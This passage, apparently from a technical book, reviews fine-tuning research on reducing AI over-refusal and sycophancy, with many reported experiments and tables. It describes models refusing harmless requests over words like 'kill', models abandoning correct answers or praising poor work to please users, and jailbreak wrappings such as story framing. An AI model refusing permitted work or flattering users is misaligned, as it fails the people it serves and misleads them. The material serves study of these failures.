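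Adding situations may not be enough, however, because the responses also have to show whether and how each situation should change the answer. In the card game, the right answer depends on the values of the face cards, and Lin and colleagues' examples showed different answers for different values. An unused tool shouldn't affect whether a model refuses to help with a crime, so the examples need to show the same refusal with and without the tool. If a dataset varied the tools but included more compliant responses when tools were present, it could teach the model to refuse less often when it has tools.

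For agents, the right response can depend on the task in more complicated ways. Deleting files safely might mean making a backup first, while sending an email safely might mean checking who will receive it. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models that imitated a safe teacher with models that imitated a teacher who did the same tasks without regard for safety. Both kinds of model learned the training tasks about equally easily, but the models with the safe teacher had considerably more trouble on new tasks. According to the paper, more training on a limited set of tasks may not solve this.

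The team that wants a less flattering model can still add a lot of diversity without writing more prompts. Its most varied dataset covers poems, business plans, sums and health beliefs, but in every example a user asks for an opinion in a single message. The team could keep those four topics and add three new situations: the user argues with an honest answer, the system prompt asks for a cheerful tone, or the model has to report on work of its own that went badly. Four topics in four situations make 16 combinations, so 100 prompts would provide about six examples of each. The cheerful system prompt can change how the model words its criticism, but the model should still say that a weak poem is weak in every situation where it judges one.

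## Can fine-tuning teach a model to refuse harm without refusing too much?

It is fairly easy to teach a model to refuse direct harmful requests, but much harder to teach it to recognize their harmful purpose. These requests also share words, phrases and framing, and a model can lower its loss by relying on those instead. Most remedies for over-refusal either add training prompts that look harmful but aren't, or change what the responses contain. They can reduce over-refusal a lot, but they often make the model somewhat less safe.

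### How refusal becomes attached to words

Suppose a dataset has 50 prompts containing the word "kill", all harmful and all followed by a refusal. A model can fit these examples perfectly by refusing to help hurt people or by refusing any prompt containing "kill". If it learns the second rule, it will also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

Now add 50 harmless prompts with the same word, each followed by a helpful answer. A model that looks only at the word can do no better than give refusal a probability of one half. For the choice between refusing and answering, its average loss is then at least

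$$-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$$

A model that also uses the rest of the sentence can bring this part of the loss close to zero, so training now favours using the whole sentence.

Kim and Kim tested whether stock refusals create such associations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful prompts, with responses that explained the danger but contained no refusal sentence. They then made five variants of the dataset, each adding the refusal sentence only to the roughly 51 responses whose prompts contained a particular word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"). The model trained on the "shoot" variant answered 72% of harmless "shoot" prompts, down from 88%, while its results on harmless "drug" and "steal" prompts stayed the same.

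The effect was weaker for "kill", where the share fell from 82% to 76%, or three of the 50 test prompts. For "money" it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in all four other variants, so most of that drop had little to do with the word. The experiment supports the idea of surface cues, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Harmless parts of a harmful prompt can also trigger refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each harmful training prompt. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for help getting documents out of a filing cabinet legally. They tested the edited prompts on an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refused anything. It refused 4% of them before safety training and 100% after SFT on harmful prompts alone. When benign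 examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71%. The model had evidently learned to refuse harmless requests that closely resembled the harmful ones.

### The four kinds of request

Users can also phrase a harmful request adversarially, for instance by wrapping it in a story or claiming special permission. Such prompts are often called jailbreaks. Since a harmless request can come in the same wrapping, a safety dataset has four cells to fill:

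| | Plain wording | Adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | "How do I kill a person?" Refuse. | A story in which an expert must explain how to kill a person. Refuse. |
| **Benign** | "How do I kill a Python process?" Answer. | The same story, but the expert explains how to kill a Python process. Answer. |

If the training data lacks any of the four combinations of plain or adversarial and harmful or benign prompts, the model can learn a shortcut. Without plain benign prompts, it can learn to refuse requests because they contain the word "kill". If the data has adversarial harmful prompts but no adversarial benign ones, it can learn to refuse requests because they are framed as stories. With only plain prompts, the model never sees that a harmful request is still harmful inside a story.

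Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, built WildJailbreak, the first large open dataset to cover all four types of prompt: plain harmful (50,050), plain benign (50,050), adversarial harmful (82,728) and adversarial benign (78,706). GPT-4 wrote the plain prompts, including benign ones with alarming words, such as how to "eliminate" bacteria when preparing sushi. Language models then rewrote the plain prompts as adversarial ones, using tactics the researchers had found in real chat logs. Each adversarial harmful prompt is paired with a refusal written for its plain version, so the dataset shows that the rewording shouldn't change the response.

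Jiang and colleagues then tested which cells mattered. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, from which they had removed refusals, plus 50,000 examples from each cell. They trained other models with some cells missing. Each column of the table tests one cell, and lower is better throughout:

| Safety data | Unsafe, plain harmful | Refused, plain benign | Unsafe, adversarial harmful | Refused, adversarial benign |
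|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 8.4% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four cells | 3.1% | 8.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful cells | 5.7% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Both plain cells | 1.9% | 6.4% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 10.4% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Both adversarial cells | 20.8% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 7.2% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

Including the adversarial benign cell reduced over-refusal the most. Without it, models that had learned to refuse adversarial harmful prompts also refused more than half of the adversarial benign ones, compared with 1.6% for the model trained on all four cells. The model trained only on adversarial harmful prompts still gave unsafe responses to 32.1% of plain harmful ones, presumably because it had partly learned to refuse the adversarial framing rather than the harm.

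Jiang and colleagues conclude that all four cells are indispensable, but the evidence for the plain benign cell is weak. Removing both benign cells raised refusals of plain benign prompts only from 8.8% to 10.0%, a difference of three of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. The 300,000 general examples may already have taught the model most of what that cell teaches. Bianchi and colleagues used only 20,000 general examples, and over-refusal rose much more as they added safety data.

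Covering all four cells also takes more data than teaching a model to refuse direct requests. When Jiang and colleagues mixed different amounts of safety data with 150,000 general examples, 2,000 safety examples helped significantly, but it took up to 60,000 to raise the average rate of satisfactory responses, across harmful and benign prompts, above 95%. Later datasets have kept the four-cell design. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), for example, started from WildJailbreak and added more adversarial prompts and 1,000 harmless exam questions that models tend to refuse.

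### Can a few well-matched benign prompts do the same job?

If over-refusal comes from cues in the harmful prompts, the most useful benign prompts should contain those same cues. Xue and colleagues tested this by training on the harmless parts left over from their harmful prompts, paired with helpful answers, and comparing 248 of these examples with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca. With the matched examples, the uncensored Llama 3 refused 21% of ordinary user prompts, compared with 57% with Alpaca. It also refused 59% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult over-refusal test, compared with almost 100%. However, unsafe responses on one benchmark of harmful prompts rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Before safety training, the model had responded unsafely to 86% of those prompts.

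The similarity of the prompts seems to matter as well as the smaller number. When the researchers reworded the leftovers to be less like the harmful prompts, refusals of ordinary user prompts rose from 21% back to at least 55%. But the comparison with Alpaca probably overstates the advantage of the matched examples. The Alpaca model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which suggests that something in the training setup made it unusually likely to refuse. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, which can miss a partial refusal or count a warning as a refusal.

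Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, started with safety-trained models and looked for prompts that still drew harmful responses. They sampled 64 responses from Llama 3 8B to each of 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, and three judge models voted on whether each response was harmful. Each prompt's hardness score was the share of its responses judged harmful. They kept the 2,388 prompts that produced both harmful and safe responses, and used one of the model's own safe responses to each as the training target.

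They then trained on either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half. In two further versions, they alternated the same harmful prompts with an equal number of adversarial benign ones, which they paired with the model's own helpful answers:

| Training data | Unsafe, adversarial harmful | Refused, adversarial benign | Refused, plain benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
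| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half plus benign | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half plus benign | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse about four in five harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Adding benign prompts reversed much of this effect, but every version still refused more harmless prompts than the model had before fine-tuning. A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, showed the same pattern but refused harmless prompts more often.

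Each harmful prompt had the same response in every dataset, so the difference between the hardest and random halves must come from the choice of prompts. In the mixed versions, choosing the hardest prompts prevented more unsafe responses but made the model refuse more adversarial benign prompts. In their DataRx experiments, Zhang and colleagues also found that training on prompts a model had failed on improved safety more than training on prompts it already refused. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that selecting prompts this way improves safety but increases over-refusal, rather than removing the trade-off between them.

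The safety gain may also be narrower than it appears in the table, because the mixed training helped mainly on prompts from the same collection as the training data. On adversarial prompts from another dataset, the original model gave unsafe responses 3.2% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the model trained on the hardest half plus benign prompts and 4.4% for the one trained on the random half plus benign prompts.

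Mixing worked much better for Jiang and colleagues than for Gupta and colleagues. Jiang's model refused only 1.6% of adversarial benign prompts. Jiang and colleagues had about 40 times as many examples per cell and a large amount of general data, and they began with a base model that did not tend to refuse. Gupta and colleagues began with a model that already refused 22.4% of such prompts. Any of these differences, or the use of different judges, could explain the gap.

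Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training a model to answer benign prompts it used to refuse can also weaken its refusal of harmful ones. Developers who add benign prompts to reduce over-refusal therefore need to measure safety again after training.

### Putting the reason before the refusal

Another way to break the link between refusals and surface cues is to change how responses begin. A language model writes from left to right, so a model that has learned to open with "I'm sorry" commits to refusing before it has written anything about what the user wants. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that when a base model's reply began with an apology, the model went on to refuse both unsafe and safe requests, sometimes including a request to stop a Python process.

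If the model writes a reason $r$ first, the decision can depend on that reason as well as on the prompt $x$:

$$p(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(\text{refuse} \mid x, r)$$

Once the model has written that the user is asking about a programming operation, a refusal should become less likely.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, tested this on 15 base models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 1,800 general examples and 200 harmful prompts with refusals. In one version the response was only a refusal, and in two others a reason came first. Either the model being trained wrote the reasons, after seeing a few examples, or GPT-4 did. These are the averages across the 15 models:

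| Response to harmful training prompts | Safe XSTest prompts answered | OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered | Malicious instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 74% | 51% | 4% |
| Model's own reason, then refusal | 85% | 60% | 6% |
| GPT-4's reason, then refusal | 91% | 65% | 4% |

Training on GPT-4's reasons reduced over-refusal on XSTest by about two thirds without an overall loss of safety on the malicious instructions. Llama 2 70B improved most, from answering 64% of the safe prompts to 96%. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. All three versions used the same harmful prompts, and none included benign prompts chosen to look harmful, so the improvement must come from the responses.

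Using Llama 2 7B, Si and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples that included a reason. When none did, the model refused to help kill a Python process, replying that it couldn't assist with "illegal or harmful activities". When half did, it advised against killing the process and suggested restarting it. When all did, it noted that the request was about programming, then explained what to do.

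The gain could come from the content of the reason or from the refusal no longer being at the start. Kim and Kim's experiments help separate the two, because they rearranged and edited the same responses. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Response to harmful training prompts | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Malicious instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% |
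| Reason, then refusal | 60% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 4% |
| Reason that names the specific request | 80% | 5% |

Moving the refusal from the beginning to the end raised the share of safe prompts answered by 21 percentage points. Surprisingly, adding the thank-you sentence removed most of the benefit of leaving out the refusal, even though the sentence has nothing to do with safety. In this dataset, only responses to harmful prompts opened with that sentence, and a warning always followed, so the model could learn to produce both whenever a prompt looked risky. Replacing the fixed refusal with 15 differently worded ones raised the share from 39% to 55%, a smaller gain than removing it.

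Reasons for refusing that named the specific request worked better than generic ones. With generic reasons, the model answered only 66% of the safe prompts. The model learns little about what made a request harmful from a reason that would fit any harmful request. Kim and Kim report that the advantage of including reasons persisted when they controlled for response length, which addresses a common objection to such comparisons.

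### Training on character instead of harms

If a dataset never mentions harmful requests, a model can't learn from it to refuse based on their wording. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model safer by training it on just 66 statements about character, most of them from a standard personality questionnaire. The model learned to agree with 45 statements about traits such as cooperation and rule-following, and to disagree with 21 about traits such as malice and sycophancy.

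The method isn't ordinary SFT. It uses latent adversarial training, which first looks for a limited change $\delta$ to the model's internal activations $f(x)$ that makes the correct response $y$ least likely. It then trains the model to give that response anyway:

$$\min_\theta \max_\delta \big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid f(x) + \delta)\big]$$

The aim is to make the character hold up under pressure, including pressure from prompts unlike anything in the training data.

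For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the rate of harmful responses fell from 17% to 5% on direct requests and to between 0% and 6% under five kinds of automated attack. Accuracy on school mathematics dropped only from 75.4% to 73.7%. When Le and colleagues reversed the answers so that the model agreed with the bad traits, it became less safe than the original under most of the attacks, so the content of the statements mattered, not just the training method. The gains were much smaller for Llama 2.

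However, the trained Llama 3 refused 97.3% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Le and colleagues present this as better calibration than that of a model trained with an earlier latent adversarial method, which refused 99.6%, but both models refused nearly every prompt. They don't give the original model's rate, so it is unclear how much of the over-refusal their training caused. Both starting models had already had safety training, so the 66 statements may have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse prompts with alarming words. The result doesn't show that character statements could replace safety examples for a base model, and it is weak evidence of what plain SFT on the same statements would do.

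### Judging the answer as well as the request

All these experiments sort requests into harmful and benign, but some requests don't clearly fit either group. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for technical details about igniting fireworks. The user might be planning a display or building a bomb, and a model that can only comply or refuse has to guess because it can't tell which from the prompt. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to refuse harmful requests, fully answered a neutrally worded version of this request but refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information.

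*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the alternative that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, which is to train the model to be as helpful as it safely can. For the fireworks question, the model can point to safety standards and the manufacturer's manual but leave out the specifications.

The SFT stage teaches the model what such responses look like:

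1. OpenAI adds the relevant safety policy to each prompt, with an instruction to consult it.
2. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought and an answer. It chooses between a full answer, a safe completion with only high-level guidance, and a refusal that offers alternatives.
3. A judge model with access to the policy filters out unsafe answers.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the original prompt, the chain of thought and the answer.

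This is context distillation with a written policy as the hidden guidance. OpenAI had already used the same procedure for o3, but with an instruction to choose only between complying and refusing.

The larger change is in the RL stage. One reward model scores how safe a response is, $s$, and another scores how helpful it is, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

With some invented scores for the fireworks question, the product works like this:

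| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General guidance with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General guidance and a pointer to the manual | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A dangerous answer gets no credit no matter how useful it is, and even a very safe response gets little if it is only a refusal. The SFT loss can't represent this ranking.

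To test the approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. They compared the two on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous prompts and about equally safe on clearly benign or malicious ones, though it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice or alternatives a higher one.

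Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They judged the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. This is good evidence for the approach as a whole, but the two versions differed in both their SFT and their RL, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would handle ambiguous requests if it had only imitated safe completions.

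## Does fine-tuning make a model less sycophantic?

Fine-tuning can largely stop a model from abandoning facts it knows in order to agree with the user, sometimes after only an hour or two of training. There is much less evidence that it can stop a model from praising a bad poem. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also often makes models more sycophantic unintentionally.

### Three kinds of sycophancy

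Different kinds of sycophancy call for different training data:

- Giving up a right answer when challenged: the developer knows the right answer, so a program can check the training responses.
- Adopting the user's opinion: there may be no correct answer, but the developer can train the model to give the same answer whatever view the user states.
- Praising poor work or a bad plan: the user shares a weak poem, and the model calls it moving. Somebody has to judge the poem before anyone can say how much praise is too much.

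Most research on remedies has dealt with facts and opinions, probably because those are easier to check.

### Where does sycophancy come from?

An early explanation for sycophancy was that human raters reward it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed Anthropic's data on which of two responses people found more helpful. They described each pair by 23 features and used these to predict people's choices. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, people preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs, so training on their preferences would reward agreement.

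*From Preference Data to Personalization* found a weaker effect in three preference datasets, using a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The gap was often largest when agreeing with the user was appropriate.

Yang and colleagues traced sycophancy through every stage of training in three open models. The table shows how many points each model's score changed up to the end of SFT and afterwards:

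| Test | Model | Base model to end of SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way to rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | −12.5 | −10.8 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | −17.9 | +7.4 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | −8.1 | −5.2 |
| Echoing opinions | SmolLM3 3B | +20.4 | −0.1 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | +8.0 | +13.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | +12.7 | +8.7 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | +35.4 | −2.1 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | +31.0 | +2.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | +27.0 | −0.5 |

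Social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points by the end of SFT and hardly changed afterwards. SFT mainly made the models validate users' feelings more and give less direct advice. The base models already tended to accept users' doubtful premises.

Yang and colleagues report that after SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. This overstates SFT's effect on the opinion test, where 50% is neutral and the base models already scored about 72%. OLMo 3's opinion score rose by 8 points during SFT and by almost 14 more afterwards, mostly during a final stage of RL on tasks with checkable answers.

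They also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They recorded how a model's internal activations differed between choosing the option that agreed with the user and choosing the other option, then measured how strongly each dataset produced the same pattern. In two of the three model families, SFT examples scored about as high on average as preference examples, or higher, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. In every family, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT.

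These scores don't prove that the datasets caused the sycophancy. High-scoring examples often contained words like "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly detect a cheerful tone. Frontier models that had been through preference training also wrote much of the SFT data, so human preferences may have shaped it indirectly. Still, a developer who cleans up only the preference data will probably miss much of the problem.

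### Teaching a model that opinions don't change facts

The best-known remedy is also a form of SFT, which Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They found that SFT on instructions made Google's PaLM models (8 to 540 billion parameters) echo users' opinions more. The 8B model, for example, repeated the user's view 26% more often. They suggest that the instruction data may not have taught the models to tell an opinion from an instruction.

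The models also tended to abandon correct answers to agree with the user. They disagreed with the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446, but when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with such a claim, they tended to agree too.

Wei and colleagues built training data in which the user's opinion was no guide to the right answer:

1. They took labelled examples from 17 public language datasets, such as the text "this movie is great" with the label "positive sentiment".
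2. They turned each example into a true or false claim, such as "'This movie is great' is not positive sentiment".
3. They invented a user with a random name, age and university, who agreed or disagreed with the claim.
4. They asked whether the model agreed, and used the correct answer as the response, whatever the user had said.

A model that knows the facts gets the lowest loss on this data by ignoring the user's opinion. But a model that can't tell whether a claim is true can't predict the right answer, so it may learn to guess whenever a user states an opinion.

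Wei and colleagues therefore tested each model on the claims in 100,000 examples, with the opinions removed, and excluded the claims it got wrong from its training set. They mixed the remaining examples with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of five to one and trained each model for 1,000 steps, which took about 90 minutes on 64 chips for a model with 62 billion parameters.

The fine-tuned models matched users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language research 4.7% to 10.0% less often, even though every question in the training data had a correct answer. Models with at least 62 billion parameters also rejected false sums almost every time, regardless of the user's opinion, although the data contained no mathematics. Fine-tuning did not reduce the models' general ability.

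The 8B model, by contrast, began to agree with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it had been guessing on the original claims. A model that guesses gets about half right by luck, so the filter keeps many claims that the model doesn't understand. The filter mattered for larger models too. One of the 62B models was almost perfect on the sums with the filter but erratic without it.

This dataset had a single prompt template and responses of one short sentence, so the improvement didn't require varied wording or explanations. But the tests used much the same format as the training data, so they don't show whether the models would also resist a user who argued over several messages.

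### Consistency training

Wei and colleagues needed a correct answer for every training question. Consistency training doesn't, because the model's own answer to a neutral question becomes the target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested it at Google DeepMind:

1. Take a question that says nothing about the user's view, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A): 5, (B): 4".
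2. Have the model answer it, and keep the response.
3. Add a biasing remark to the question, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
4. Fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the question with the remark, in one pass over the data.

The developer samples a response from the model, adds an unhelpful remark to the prompt, and trains the model to give the same response. This works like context distillation, except that context distillation removes a helpful instruction from the prompt. Because the training prompt differs from the one that produced the response, the model learns from its own samples wherever the remark would have changed its answer; otherwise the average update is zero.

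Irpan and colleagues compared this method with DPO and with SFT on "stale" data. For DPO, they used the response to the neutral question as the preferred response and the response to the biased question as the rejected one. The stale data consisted of responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model.

They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user. The second is its accuracy on the ordinary exam, with no suggestions:

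| Model | Untrained | SFT on stale responses | DPO | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

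Consistency training reduced sycophancy in all five models with little effect on accuracy. DPO did best on the smallest model but made Gemini 2.5 Flash more sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues also trained the model's internal activations, rather than its words, to match those for the neutral question, which reduced sycophancy about as well.

The comparison with stale responses tests the effect of response quality fairly directly. Fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on stale responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, lowered its exam accuracy by 24 points and made it more sycophantic. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses may be both less accurate than the student model's own and less familiar to it, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

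The results on jailbreaks suggest that an older teacher isn't always a problem. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to disguised harmful requests as it did to plain ones. Training on its own responses cut the attack success rate on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model then answered only 73.1% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, down from 98.1%. Training on responses from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash left the attack success rate higher, at 11.2%, but the model answered 87.5% of the harmless prompts. Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash may not have been outdated enough to do much harm.

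Consistency training also has a limit, because it teaches the model to repeat whatever answer it gives to the neutral question. If the model gets a sum wrong with no user opinion in the prompt, it learns to give the same wrong answer when the user states an opinion.

### Changing only part of the network

SFT normally changes parameters throughout a model, including many that have nothing to do with sycophancy. Pinpoint tuning instead measures how much each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) contributes to sycophantic answers, then trains only the heads that contribute most. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) concluded that this reduced sycophancy significantly more than ordinary SFT, without loss of general ability.

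In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), O'Brien, Seto and colleagues trained only about 3% of the neurons in certain layers. To choose them, they broke the model's activations into simpler features and trained a classifier to recognise sycophancy from those features. As in consistency training, they paired biased questions with responses to neutral versions of those questions, but the responses came from Gemini rather than from the model being trained.

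They tested two Gemma 2 models on questions where the user states an opinion. The table shows how often each model preferred the answer that matched it:

| Training | 2B: language research | 2B: philosophy | 2B: politics | 9B: language research | 9B: philosophy | 9B: politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 74% |
| Wei and colleagues' data | 49% | 80% | 49% | 99% | 99% | 75% |
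| Pinpoint tuning | 90% | 90% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 74% |
| Selected neurons | 50% | 50% | 80% | 83% | 61% | 86% |

Training selected neurons reduced agreement with the user on research and philosophy but increased it on politics in both models. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless say the method reduces sycophancy on all three topics. The 2B model's scores of almost exactly 50% could mean that it no longer followed the user's opinion, or that it had started to pick the same letter every time.

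Pinpoint tuning had almost no effect in this study, perhaps partly because O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on data about facts and tested it on opinions.

It did better on facts in a comparison by Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They used SmolLM3 3B and a set of 1,000 true-or-false questions, of which they kept 100 for testing. Their own method is a form of RL that doesn't need correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times and also predicts, each time, what percentage of people would say "true". The reward, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, favours answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If a share $\bar{x}$ of the responses give an answer and the average prediction for it is $\bar{y}$ (a geometric mean), this part of the reward is

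$$\log \frac{\bar{x}}{\bar{y}}$$

Suppose every response predicts that 75% of responses will say "true", but only 60% do. The responses that say "true" earn $\ln(0.60/0.75) \approx -0.22$, and those that say "false" earn $\ln(0.40/0.25) \approx 0.47$. The reward also includes a term for accurate predictions. Mytsyk and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions and in a large enough group, an answer that merely follows the user earns less on average than an honest one.

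They measured how often the model changed its answer when the user stated a view. Some models trained with a plain prompt and others with one that also asked for the prediction, so the researchers tested all of them with both:

| Training | Needs correct answers? | Answers changed, plain prompt | Answers changed, prediction prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23–24% | 24–31% |
| SFT on synthetic opinions | Yes | 1% | 2% |
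| Pinpoint tuning | Yes | 3% | 19% |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | No | 4% | 7% |
| RL on correct answers | Yes | 5% | 2% |

(The starting rates vary partly because each one covers only the questions with readable answers both times.)

SFT in the style of Wei and colleagues did best and used about one eightieth of the compute of the Bayesian Truth Serum. But the test had only 100 questions and each method had only one training run, so a gap of two or three points means little. Pinpoint tuning failed under the other prompt by a large enough margin to take seriously. Its accuracy fell by 15 points even when the user expressed no view. Training only 32 attention heads on one format may have taught the model something specific to that format.

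The Bayesian Truth Serum could still be useful when nobody knows the correct answers, although it had little effect on the same questions in three of the four other small models that Mytsyk and colleagues tried. The theory behind it is also incomplete, since a version that rewarded only accurate predictions and ignored the answers reduced sycophancy nearly as much. The comparison didn't include consistency training, which is ordinary SFT and doesn't need correct answers either.

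### How SFT can make a model more sycophantic

Many developers want their assistants to sound friendly. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) found that training for warmth also makes models more sycophantic. The researchers instructed the rewriter to add caring language, sincere reassurance and validation of the user's feelings to responses, while keeping all factual details unchanged and making the responses only slightly longer.

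If the rewriter followed those instructions, the new responses were no less accurate than the old ones, and the change of tone made the model less accurate. The odds calculation for the candid adviser and the flatterer suggests a possible reason. Both a flatterer and a kind but honest friend could have written a warm, correct response, so the data does little to rule out the flatterer. Warm responses that contradict the user would be stronger evidence against the flatterer. This problem is easy to miss because someone who judged quality by reading the responses might well prefer the warm versions.

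Training a model to represent a group's opinions has less predictable effects. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to give the most common survey answers of 13 American demographic groups, such as Democrats or people with high incomes. They turned the survey questions into chat questions and paired them with replies that argued for one answer without hedging. They trained separate models with SFT and DPO, then tested them on questions that didn't mention the group.

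Some tests used Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the author to be in the wrong. SFT made all 52 models more direct, by more than a point on a five-point scale, probably because the training replies never hedged. Most also validated the author less, but nearly all the models accepted the author's account of the conflict more fully than before.

On factual questions, Zhao and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model lost when the user doubted the right answer or suggested a wrong one. OLMo 3 7B lost an average of 11.9 points after SFT, compared with 4.2 after DPO on the same data. SFT also did worse than DPO for both Qwen models, but slightly better for Llama 3.1 8B. DPO also matched the groups' opinions better, so SFT's larger losses were not a trade-off for a closer match. Each model had only one training run, but the gap for OLMo 3 is large.

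One of the posts shows why some of these scores are hard to interpret. In it, a father wouldn't let his 14-year-old daughter join an astronomy club. A model trained with DPO on Democrats' opinions called him "a concerned and involved parent" but questioned his decision. The model trained on Republicans' opinions told him more coolly that he wasn't in the wrong. The judge gave the first reply 3 out of 5 for validation and the second only 1, although the second endorsed the decision. Zhao and colleagues point out that such differences may reflect the opinions a model has learned about families rather than its willingness to please the user.

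### Do remedies for one kind of sycophancy help with the others?

In the original experiments by Wei and colleagues, training on factual claims also reduced agreement with opinions. When O'Brien and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on the same data, its agreement with opinions barely changed. The data also made both Gemma models more willing to accept delusional statements, with scores rising from 2.90 to 3.52 for the 2B model and from 3.00 to 3.55 for the 9B model.

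None of these remedies has been properly tested on praise for poor work. The closest test, used by O'Brien and colleagues, measures how much a model favours the user's idea over someone else's, with zero meaning no bias. Pinpoint tuning moved the score from 0.53 to −0.04 in the 2B model and from 0.98 to 0.67 in the 9B model. Training selected neurons instead raised it to 0.66 in the 2B model but lowered it to 0.54 in the 9B model.

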